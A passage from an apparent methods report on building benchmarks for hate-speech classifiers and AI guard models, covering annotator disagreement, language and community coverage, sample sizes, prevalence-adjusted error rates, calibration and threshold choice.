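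The table adds a second classifier, which gives the same post a score of 0.6 and flags it.

| Reference | Score of 0.2, not flagged | Score of 0.6, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Correct | False alarm |
| Soft label, Manhattan distance | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Soft label, cross-entropy | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Annotators outside the group, distance | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Annotators inside the group, distance | 1.60 | 0.80 |

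The classifier that does not reflect the targeted group's judgments scores better against the majority label, and the two classifiers score almost the same against the soft label. Only the group labels show which group's judgments each classifier departs from. Averaging the distances for the two groups would also hide this, because the average is 0.86 for both classifiers.

### Problems with the soft measures

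A classifier that output 0.4, exactly matching the annotators' split on this post, would still have a cross-entropy of 0.67, while a perfect prediction on a unanimous post has a cross-entropy of 0. A benchmark with more contested posts would therefore make every product look worse. Cross-entropy is also infinite if a guard model assigns "safe" a probability of 1 and even one annotator disagrees.

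The Learning With Disagreements competition, which tests software on datasets that keep annotators' individual votes, scored entries with cross-entropy in earlier editions. For 2025, Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it with the Manhattan distance for unordered categories and the Wasserstein distance for ordered ones. The Wasserstein distance measures how far a classifier's answer is from the annotators' answers on the scale. If every annotator chooses low risk, the Manhattan distance is 2 whether a brand-safety tool answers medium or high. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for medium and 2 for high, which is fairer because medium is closer to low.

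A classifier can do well on distance measures by hedging. One that gave every post a score of 0.5 would be only 0.2 away from the soft label in the example, closer than either classifier in the table. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a middling score can mean either that readers will disagree or that the model is uncertain. In that study, a model trained to predict how many of five annotators would find an unstated argument in a tweet had almost the same F1 score as a model that gave only a single probability (0.675 and 0.671), so F1 could not show whether predicting the votes had been worthwhile. A benchmark can discourage hedging by including many clear items, since a score of 0.5 on a unanimous post is a distance of 1 from the label.

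### What large panels have found

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents unusually many ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. These conversations are similar to the material that guard models screen. One part of DICES has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 Americans. The researchers removed 19 of these 123 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

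The researchers also asked trust-and-safety specialists to judge the 350 conversations. The specialists disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. They called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the crowd considered safe, and 4% safe that the crowd considered unsafe. If the crowd supplied the reference labels, a guard model that matched the specialists perfectly would appear to raise false alarms on 30% of the conversations. The specialists write the guidelines for raters, so some of this gap may reflect their better knowledge of the policy. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and poor task design.

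*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected judgments from 4,309 raters in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, on how offensive 4,554 English comments were. At least three people from each region rated every comment. The regions' majority verdicts differed most on comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, and less on comments that the researchers had picked because earlier raters had disagreed about them. A benchmark that discarded contested items would therefore lose many of the comments that are most useful for detecting bias.

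However, two people from the same region agreed only slightly more than two people from different regions. Agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 across them, where 1 would be perfect. Choosing contested comments kept these figures low.

Annotators' beliefs can predict their ratings better than their demographics do. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave anti-Black posts much lower ratings for racism (a correlation of −0.57). Those who thought hate speech was harmful gave higher ratings (0.53). Black and white raters differed much less, with average offensiveness ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

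A second study had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings for each. Conservative raters were more likely to call posts in African-American English offensive or racist. In the first study, the raters' own race made no clear difference. Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions and gave no definition of toxicity, so a detailed policy might have narrowed these gaps. Their results still show that a panel balanced by race can be unbalanced in its beliefs, so designers should record relevant attitudes as well as demographics.

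### Choosing a jury

A majority vote gives most weight to whichever group supplied the most annotators. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make that choice explicit. Their system works in four steps:

1. It learns from past labels how each annotator tends to judge comments.
2. The operator specifies a jury, such as six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups.
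3. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the specification and predicts how each would judge a new comment.
4. It combines the predictions into a verdict and shows how the jurors split.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to specify juries for classifying toxic comments. The moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset, and non-binary people 31.5 times. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications.

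Benchmark designers can let buyers choose whose judgments count without using a model to predict votes. If they recruit enough annotators and publish each vote, a buyer can select a panel and recalculate every product's error rates. With predicted votes, the reference labels would come from another model, and such predictions are not yet reliable. In a 2025 competition, teams had to predict whether particular people had labelled replies as ironic. The best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent label. The systems had also seen other labels by the same people, which they would not have for a new panel.

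That competition also provides little evidence that demographics help predict people's votes. The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped a lot and that demographic details made almost no difference, although another team got better results by using nationality and ethnicity. None of the four datasets concerned harmful content, which the 2023 edition had covered, so these results may not carry over to hate speech.

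### Turning votes into a verdict

A platform has to delete a post or leave it up, and a 60–40 split among annotators does not determine which it should do. The designers can solve this by publishing a rule before testing any product. For a policy against demeaning a group, the rule might count a post as harmful if at least half of all annotators, or at least two-thirds of a panel from the targeted group, judge it harmful. Under this rule, the post in the example would be harmful, and the classifier that did not flag it would have missed it.

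A product's main results should also be based on its decisions, because most vendors never promised to predict how people would vote. Hartmann and colleagues want the score of any successor to Perspective to reflect how much people agree, but Perspective's own scores did not. For products sold as measuring agreement, distance from soft labels is a useful additional result.

Small panels are a more serious problem. If exactly half of a targeted group objected to a post, three randomly chosen members would still all object one time in eight, so the three votes in the example are weak evidence about the group. Soft labels have the same problem. Suppose 40% of the population would flag a post, and a classifier gives it exactly that score. The average Manhattan distance would still be about 0.33 with five annotators and about 0.08 with 100, purely because of who happened to be on the panel.

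DICES shows that large panels are possible, but only for a few hundred items. A benchmark could use small panels for most items and larger ones for posts about particular groups. It could also average a group's results over many posts, which reduces noise if different people judge different posts. If the same three people judge 400 posts, their 1,200 votes still reflect the views of only three people.

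Even on a large panel, members of the same group can disagree. Chance and colleagues found very low agreement within the communities they studied, although they had only a handful of annotators for each slur and recruited them through networks of people who work in AI. Davani and colleagues also warn against treating one cultural group's labels as more correct than another's. Results for a group should therefore show how its members split, and the group should get its own label only where they largely agree. Designers should never use someone's ethnicity or gender to infer how they would vote.

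Finally, a vendor could use the evidence on disagreement to dismiss every error as a matter of opinion. Reporting results separately for clear and contested items limits that excuse. Suppose at least 90% of annotators agree on 800 of 1,000 posts, and a product misclassifies 40 of those and 90 of the other 200. The vendor would still have to explain the 40 errors on clear posts, even if it disputed the other 90. Designers must set the threshold for a clear item before they see any product's answers, or vendors will lobby to have their mistakes reclassified as contested.

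The two sets of results can also rank products differently. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested general-purpose models on 300 TikTok posts that the platform had removed. Annotators largely agreed on which posts were political (alpha 0.81) but agreed much less on which were intolerant (0.48). The largest of three Qwen models recognised political posts better than the mid-sized one (F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.83), but the mid-sized model came closer to the annotators' votes on intolerance.

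Ruiz and colleagues split their test by question, so they treated a verdict of intolerance as contested even when it was unanimous. A benchmark should instead sort individual items and mark those on which the panel as a whole disagrees but annotators from the targeted group agree. It should also publish the share of contested items for each targeted group. Otherwise a vendor could cite a low error rate on clear items even if most posts about one minority were in the contested set.

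## Which topics, languages and communities must it cover?

A benchmark can reveal errors only on the kinds of content it contains. Its designers can sample real content at random, or they can write items to test particular distinctions, such as the difference between insulting someone with a slur and reporting that somebody else did. A random sample shows how a product performs in use, but few of the items will be harmful. Purpose-written items show which distinctions a product gets wrong, but not how often those distinctions arise in real content.

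### Built tests

HateCheck is the best-known purpose-built test set for hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers check one function of a program at a time. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, partly about what moderation systems get wrong. The resulting set has 3,728 short English sentences in 29 tests, of which 18 cover kinds of hate and 11 cover harmless content that resembles it.

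The minimal pair "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants" differs by one word, so a classifier that flags both sentences has probably reacted to "immigrants". Perspective API caught 98.6% of the sentences that expressed strong dislike of a group but accepted only 54% of the positive ones. SiftNinja, another commercial service, accepted every positive sentence but caught only 7.9% of the hostile ones. Testing only hostile sentences, or only positive ones, would have made one of these products look excellent.

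Researchers have since extended the method to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) has 36,582 cases in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Polish. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It tested 12 language models, of which OpenAI's o3 had the best F1 score, from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. The models generally handled threats and slurs well but did worst on counter-speech, a weakness HateCheck also found in Perspective.

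Ng and colleagues also had a language model write 19,802 more cases. Native speakers approved 72% of a small sample of these, compared with 83% of the cases made from human-checked templates. Many of the generated sentences also missed the distinction they were supposed to test, and those in Indonesian averaged only 0.47 out of 1 on this measure. Designers can use a model to produce drafts, but people need to check each one.

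### Random samples

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the most ambitious random sample so far, drawn from all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After removing retweets, it took 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average only 0.7% were hateful, and the Kenyan sample contained just 31 hateful tweets.

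The researchers measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all thresholds. It is 100% if every hateful item scores higher than every non-hateful item. Its mean across models and languages was 87.2% on the HateCheck tests, 40% on academic hate-speech datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table gives the results for Perspective, in per cent.

| Language | HateCheck tests | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
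|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1 | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| French | 96.9 | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| German | 96.0 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Spanish | 96.0 | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| Portuguese | 94.6 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| Arabic | 89.6 | 18.7 | 10.2 |

Much of this fall comes from the rarity of hate on Twitter. A classifier that ranked items at random would have an average precision of about 69% on the English HateCheck, where 69% of the cases are hateful, but about 0.4% on the English tweets. Perspective's 10.1% is therefore far better than chance, and the drop from 95.1% doesn't prove that it is worse at recognizing hate in real tweets. But a platform's content is just as unbalanced, so the low figure is closer to the performance a customer would get.

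The random sample also revealed problems that rarity does not explain. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Political hate, such as a German tweet calling the Greens vermin, was more common than academic datasets suggest. Average precision was higher where the groups targeted in academic datasets resembled those targeted on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no clear difference. This is weak evidence because there were only 12 samples, but it suggests that adding data will not help much if the groups it covers differ from those targeted on the platform.

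A random sample of posts gives an unread tweet the same weight as one that thousands of people read. The same team's follow-up, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, therefore added 15,000 tweets per language and country, sampled in proportion to their early likes, replies and shares. The equivalent would be a sample of advertisement views for brand-safety tools and a sample of real conversations for guard models, though chatbot companies keep most of those conversations private.

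### Why an audit needs both

A constructed test set such as HateCheck measures how often a classifier errs on each kind of post, while a random sample shows how common each kind is. Suppose a service wrongly flags 84% of posts that quote hate in order to condemn it, roughly Perspective's error rate on HateCheck's test of such posts, and 5% of posts that are rude but not hateful. If a random sample shows that 0.1% of posts quote hate to condemn it and 5% are merely rude, the service would wrongly flag 840 of the first kind and 2,500 of the second among a million posts. A platform that wanted fewer false alarms overall should start with the rude posts, despite their lower error rate.

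A random sample alone would not show how often the service blocks people who speak out against hate. Among 20,000 posts, only about 20 would quote hate to condemn it. The service would wrongly block about 17 of these, but those mistakes would be hard to notice among its other false alarms. This calculation is approximate because the sentences in purpose-built datasets are shorter and clearer than real posts.

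### Why a translated English set is not enough

Translating a test can show whether a product works in another language at all. *WildGuardTestJP* (Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues, 2026) translated an English test for guard models into Japanese. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 67.1 on the translated prompts, compared with 88.5 for PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model. Seven people labelled 200 of the translated items, and their verdicts on whether a prompt was harmful matched the English labels 79.5% of the time. But every item was translated from English, so the test contains no dangerous request that only a Japanese speaker would think of making.

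Some English tests have no equivalent in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* omits reclaimed slurs because most of its languages had no direct counterpart. Language experts adapted its remaining cases and chose different target groups for each language, including lower-caste people in Hindi. Ng and colleagues also left out reclaimed slurs, and they consulted local laws, which led them to include people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. A literal translation of the English HateCheck would not include either group.

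Dialect and script also matter. The Arabic cases in *Multilingual HateCheck* are in Egyptian Arabic, so a good score is weak evidence that a classifier works on Moroccan or Algerian posts. People also write Arabic in Latin letters and numerals. The model that Röttger and colleagues tested caught 60.9% of hateful cases written this way, compared with 82.9% of openly hostile statements in Arabic script.

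Many people switch languages within a sentence, which can help them evade a filter. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six multilingual tests to a Hindi version of HateCheck, and every model tested did very poorly on them. Ng and colleagues describe language mixing as common in Southeast Asia but leave tests of it to future work.

### One meme, five countries

Even a perfect translation can need a different label. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) contains 300 memes, each in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five people from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India or China labelled each version in their own language. Only the Germans considered the meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful, probably because they remembered the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015 and the dispute over refugees that followed.

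On average, two countries' majority labels agreed on 74% of the memes. The United States and India agreed least, at 67%. But two groups of five annotators drawn at random from all the countries agreed on only about 79%, so most of the disagreement would have occurred even without differences in nationality. Agreement was lowest on LGBTQ+ memes, at 61%, although these were all about transgender people and used only three pictures.

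Researchers building a meme dataset for comparison between countries had to leave out memes with wordplay because the jokes might not work in translation. Such a dataset will miss some of the most local forms of hate, so a benchmark also needs items originally written in each language.

Bui and colleagues also tested five AI models, varying the language and the form of the input. In 42 of 50 combinations, the models matched the American labels best, often even when the meme was in another language. An audit that used only American labels would give products higher scores for matching American judgments.

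### African languages

In 2019, Facebook had translated its community standards into only 41 of the 111 languages it supported. Posts in Somali celebrating the militant group al-Shabaab stayed up for months, although Facebook banned praise of terrorist groups. By 2021, the company reported that it could moderate hate speech in around 70 languages, but people in Ethiopia alone speak more than 70.

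Twitter's data service recognised only two African languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so a benchmark for African languages cannot simply copy HateDay's method. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) instead collected tweets mainly by searching for keywords, usernames and locations. The resulting datasets cover 15 languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Zulu and Moroccan Arabic. Native speakers labelled the tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral.

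The keyword "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, and most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot were neutral. For Hausa and several other languages, annotators therefore first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive. As a result, the data can't be used to measure how common hate is, and hateful tweets without the keywords are probably underrepresented. The dataset has no hateful tweets about disabled people in eight of its 15 languages, so it can't be used to test whether a product protects them in those languages.

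The targets of hate also differ between languages. Most of the hateful tweets in Tigrinya were about politics, while most of those in Swahili were about ethnicity. A single "African languages" score would hide these differences.

Muhammad and colleagues tested research models and general-purpose language models but no commercial moderation service. HateDay tested one such service, Perspective, on tweets from Nigeria and found an average precision of 8.6%, compared with 30.9% for a classifier trained on Nigerian data. The Nigerian classifier had an advantage because its training data and HateDay partly shared a definition of hate.

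Chatbots treat languages unequally too. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent sensitive questions to 15 models and found that 24.9% of the answers in Zulu were partial or evasive, compared with 14.3% in German. The study measured the chatbots' own replies, so it cannot show whether guard models have the same problem.

### Harmless content that resembles harm

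Topics also need coverage on the harmless side. The invented pairs below show the kind of item that would test for costly false alarms.

| Topic | Harmful item | Acceptable near-neighbour | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | A post praising a massacre | A report that quotes the killer | The newspaper loses advertising |
| Health | A page promoting starvation diets | Advice on recovering from anorexia | Patients do not find the advice |
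| Sexual education | A pornographic advertisement | A guide to contraception | A teenager's question goes unanswered |
| LGBTQ+ people | A slur aimed at a gay man | A gay man using the word about himself | A platform silences him |
| Religion | A call to drive Muslims out of a town | A mosque's notice of prayer times | Worshippers miss the notice |

The right label still depends on the policy, since a toy company may reasonably avoid advertising beside the guide to contraception.

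Existing data cover these topics unevenly. HateCheck has cases similar to those in the last two rows, but its labels, like those of HateDay and AfriHate, cover only hate or abuse. None of the three can show how often a brand-safety tool flags medical advice. The follow-up to HateDay comes closer because its annotators also marked adult content in 300,000 tweets. An auditor could use those labels to look for posts about sexual health that a service mistakes for pornography, although there may be few such posts.

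A cheaper approach would be to draw random pages from health charities, LGBTQ+ magazines, religious organisations and news sites. Nearly all the pages from the first three would be acceptable under most policies, so annotators would mainly need to check those a product flags. This would give an approximate false-alarm rate for each kind of publisher. News pages would need fuller labelling, since many advertisers deliberately avoid some of them.

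### Images, video and audio

Text-only tests miss harm that depends on a picture. Bui and colleagues found that the best model scored 65.4 against American labels with only the memes' captions, and 75.8 with the pictures as well. They chose memes that needed both, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary posts. Memes suit minimal pairs because designers can put a hateful and a harmless caption on the same picture. *FBHM* (2026) has extended functional testing to hateful memes.

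Most public datasets of hateful images are in English. Zefr's labelled video clips cover only three brand-safety categories, and they cannot substitute for recordings of podcasts or live voice chat, which may have no picture or caption. Benchmark designers could start with short recordings in which the same words are spoken sincerely, sarcastically or as a quotation, and keep the audio so that products are not tested on transcripts alone.

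### Filled and empty cells

No benchmark can cover every combination of topic, language, community and medium, because each combination needs enough items to give a reliable error rate. Designers should start with the languages and media in which vendors already sell their products, and publish a table of what they leave out. They should also report results separately for each combination, so that a vendor cannot use a good English score to sell a product for Swahili. The table below shows what the datasets discussed so far would contribute. Its language rows refer to hate speech in text unless otherwise noted.

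| Content | Real content | Built tests |
|---|---|---|
| English | Filled (HateDay), but thin for Kenya | Filled (HateCheck) |
| Arabic, French, German, Portuguese, Spanish | Filled (HateDay) | Filled, mostly for one variety of each language (Multilingual HateCheck) |
| Indonesian | Filled (HateDay) | Filled (SEAHateCheck) |
| Turkish | Filled (HateDay) | Left out |
| Hindi, Mandarin, Polish, Thai, Vietnamese | Left out | Filled (Multilingual HateCheck, SEAHateCheck) |
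| Japanese | Left out | Thin: translated chatbot prompts and replies (WildGuardTestJP) |
| Hausa, Swahili, Zulu and other African languages | Thin: mostly keyword searches (AfriHate) | Left out |
| Mixed languages | Thin: incidental cases (AfriHate) | Thin: six tests based on Hindi (HateCheckHIn) |
| News, health and sexual-education pages | Left out | Left out |
| Memes | Thin: 300 memes in five languages (Multi3Hate) | Thin: hateful memes only (FBHM) |
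| Video | Thin: three brand-safety categories (Zefr) | Left out |
| Podcasts and voice chat | Left out | Left out |

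## How large must the benchmark be, and which numbers should it report?

A benchmark with about 680 acceptable items per group could show that a classifier's false-alarm rate is 15% for one group and 10% for another. Repeating that test for every combination of 12 groups, ten topics and eight languages would take about 650,000 items. Designers can use far fewer items if they accept less detail. They should report false-alarm and miss rates separately, because precision and F1 change with the share of harmful items in the test.

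### Precision when harm is rare

Suppose a classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and acceptable items, 97.8% of its flags are correct. On a platform where 0.5% of posts are harmful, 100,000 posts include 500 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 450 of them. It also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 acceptable posts, so only 450 of its 2,440 flags are correct, a precision of 18.4%.

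The general formula, where p is the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, is:

precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

At a prevalence of 0.5%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45% for half of the flags to be correct. Prevalence also varies between countries. Tonneau and colleagues found that 1.7% of Indian tweets and 0.2% of Kenyan tweets were hateful. If its two error rates were the same in both countries, the imaginary classifier would have a precision of 44% in India and 8% in Kenya.

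F1 includes precision, so it also depends on prevalence. The headline score from Artificial Analysis averages F1 over three datasets, including ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, and XSTest, where 44% are unsafe. The imaginary classifier would score 83 on ToxicChat and 94 on XSTest, but 31 on the platform. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed, which do not depend on prevalence.

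### Correcting for an enriched sample

Random samples contain so few harmful posts that designers usually add more. If they randomly sample harmful and acceptable posts separately, they can measure the two error rates directly and put the platform's real prevalence into the formula. If they use a keyword search to find suspicious posts, they must also weight each item by the number of posts it represents.

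Suppose a search selects 20,000 of a platform's million posts. Annotators label 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the other 980,000, so each labelled post from the search represents 10 posts and each from the rest represents 490. They find 400 harmful posts in the labelled sample from the search and two in the sample from the rest. The classifier catches 360 of the 400 and neither of the two. It also wrongly flags 160 acceptable posts in the first sample and 20 in the second.

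| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10.4% | 27.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 24.0% |

The weighted miss rate depends heavily on the two harmful posts that annotators found outside the search results. If they had found only one, the rate would be 19.8%. Designers should therefore label many more posts from outside the search results. Weighting also can't make invented test sentences resemble real posts.

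### How many items does it take to find a bias?

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of items an auditor needs. For two equally large groups with false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, it becomes:

acceptable items per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 10% and 15%, the result is about 680 items per group. Larger biases take far fewer items to detect. Telling 10% from 30% takes about 60 per group, while telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800.

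Testing for the five-point gap everywhere would require 680 × 12 × 10 × 8, or about 650,000, acceptable items. With five labels each, that is about 3.3 million judgements, which would cost roughly $360,000 to $490,000 at the crowd rates of 11 to 15 cents given earlier.

Measuring miss rates requires a similar number of harmful items, which are harder to find. At the average prevalence of 0.7% in Tonneau and colleagues' data, annotators would have to read about 97,000 random posts to find 680 hateful ones. If a classifier missed three of the 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan sample, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 25%.

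Making this many comparisons would also produce false findings. Comparing 11 groups with a twelfth in each of the 80 combinations of topic and language makes 880 tests. At the 5% significance level, about 44 would appear to show a bias even if the classifier had none. A stricter threshold that allowed for this would triple the number of items needed. Treating an isolated gap as provisional and testing it again on new items would require fewer.

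### Reducing the number of labels

The simplest way to shrink the benchmark is to compare the 12 groups across all topics and languages together, which takes about 8,200 acceptable items, or 41,000 labels at five per item. But an average could hide a bias that exists only in Hausa posts about health.

Statistical pooling is a compromise that estimates the error rate in a small cell from related cells as well as its own data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a test set of 5,000 hospital patients, of whom 2,689 were women but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Applied to a benchmark, the paper's method would start from an overall rate and add effects for the group, topic and language. It would then add an adjustment for the particular combination, which stays close to zero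 unless the data strongly support a larger one.

Herlihy and colleagues found this pooling method considerably more accurate than calculating each cell separately, especially for small groups. They tested it on hospital and speech-recognition data, not on content classifiers. The method pulls estimates for unusual cells towards the pattern of the others, so it may understate a bias that affects only one combination. Designers should mark pooled estimates and publish the raw counts beside them.

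Pairing reduces the number of items needed even more when the aim is to isolate the effect of a group's name. Suppose a classifier flags 8% of harmless sentences whichever group they name, another 2% only when they name Christians, and another 7% only when they name Muslims. Its false-alarm rates are 10% for Christians and 15% for Muslims, as before. Because the two versions of each sentence are otherwise identical, about 280 pairs would be enough to detect the difference, or 560 items instead of 1,360. As with the swaps described earlier, annotators must check that changing the name has not changed the label.

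Five labels per item may be too many or too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer ratings on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), however, found that rating each document once was more reproducible than rating half as many documents twice.

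The number of ratings needed depends on the data and the measure. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated two models, one with 30% of its answers changed at random, and looked for the smallest set of ratings that could tell them apart. When they compared majority votes on social media comments, 2,500 ratings were enough, with one per comment. On the DICES chatbot conversations, they needed 5,000, with 40 per conversation.

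The number of different annotators matters too. The 2,500 figure accounts for the same people rating comments in batches of 20. When Pandita and colleagues ignored this, 500 ratings appeared to be enough. Designers could run a small pilot before choosing the number of labels.

### Reducing the number of queries

Query fees make it expensive to test every new version on a large benchmark, even after the labels exist. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method that chooses which items to send. It estimates the gap between two groups in how well a service ranks harmful items above harmless ones:

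1. The auditor sends the service a small starting sample that covers both groups and both labels.
2. The software trains two small language models to reproduce the scores received so far. It pushes one towards the largest gap consistent with those scores and the other towards the smallest.
3. The auditor sends the items on which the two models disagree most, since the service's scores for these should rule out more possibilities.
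4. The software retrains both models and repeats the process until their estimates of the gap are close together. The midpoint is the result.

The table shows how many queries the method needed before its average error fell below a given limit, compared with an ordinary sample balanced by group.

| System tested | Error limit | New method | Ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
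| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a classifier that the researchers deliberately made very biased. On the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold, or less than a third at the looser limit. The method's stated range contained the true gap only 33% to 37% of the time on that model, although it usually missed by about 0.01.

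The method assumes that all of the roughly 50,000 items in the pool are already labeled, so it does not reduce the labeling work. It also measures ranking rather than false alarms at a particular threshold, though Hartmann and colleagues say it could be adapted. It would be most useful for monitoring updates between full audits.

### What 1,400 items can show

A much smaller benchmark can still expose large failures. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign ones. Every model judged the same items, except that the guard models in the table skipped the dataset on everyday morality, so their results are not exactly comparable with those of the other models. Hu published each decision and confidence score.

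| Model | Type | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General-purpose | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | General-purpose | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | General-purpose | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |

Llama 3.1 flagged nearly everything, while OLMo 2 missed more than half of the harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which helps explain its misses.

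The five models in Hu's main ranking are small, open and old, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current commercial products perform. GPT-5.4-mini, which Hu tested outside the ranking, had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 19.4%. The benchmark is also entirely in English and includes no results by group.

Hu found that about 100 items per dataset were enough to rank the five models reliably. But the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and products a buyer would seriously consider are likely to be much closer together. With 100 benign items, a measured false-alarm rate of 10% has a 95% interval of about 5% to 17%, so it could not be distinguished from 15%.

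To choose between models, Hu adds up the cost of their errors, where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

cost = (1 − p)f + pλm

OLMo 2 has the lowest cost of the models compared when harm is rare and both errors cost the same. But at a prevalence of 0.5%, its cost would be about 0.10, compared with 0.005 for flagging nothing. A miss would have to cost more than 42 times as much as a false alarm for OLMo 2 to be worth using. Buyers who use this formula should therefore include "no classifier" among the options.

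### What calibration adds

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts decisions into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of items in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

All six general-purpose models in Hu's study were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.126 to 0.368. Hu corrected this by dividing the logarithm of each model's odds by a fitted number, called a temperature. For Mistral 7B the temperature was 5.7, which lowers a confidence of 99% to about 69%. The correction reduced the errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision.

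Calibration makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it does not show whether a classifier is good. OLMo 2 had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models but also the highest miss rate. Correcting the scores also does not change which items have the lowest confidence. If people reviewed the least confident half of each model's decisions, the error rate on the remaining half would be 8.4% for Gemma 2 and 24.7% for OLMo 2.

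Calibration also depends on prevalence. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm on a balanced benchmark, the same score means only about a 4% chance on a platform where 0.5% of posts are harmful. A benchmark that reports calibration should state the assumed prevalence.

### Where to set the threshold

Testing products at their vendors' default thresholds shows what most customers will get. But a product may look worse only because its vendor chose a cautious setting. Auditors can instead adjust the thresholds so that all products have the same false-alarm rate, or plot the share of harmful content each one catches at every false-alarm rate.

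This choice can reverse a ranking. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models and general-purpose models on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests to chatbots. The last column summarises the curve for false-alarm rates up to 10%, with a score of 1 being perfect.

| Model | F1 at default | False alarms at default | Harm caught at 5% false alarms | Harm caught at 10% | Curve up to 10% |
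|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8 | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 0.728 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% | 0.479 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1 | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% | 0.598 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5 | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% | 0.549 |

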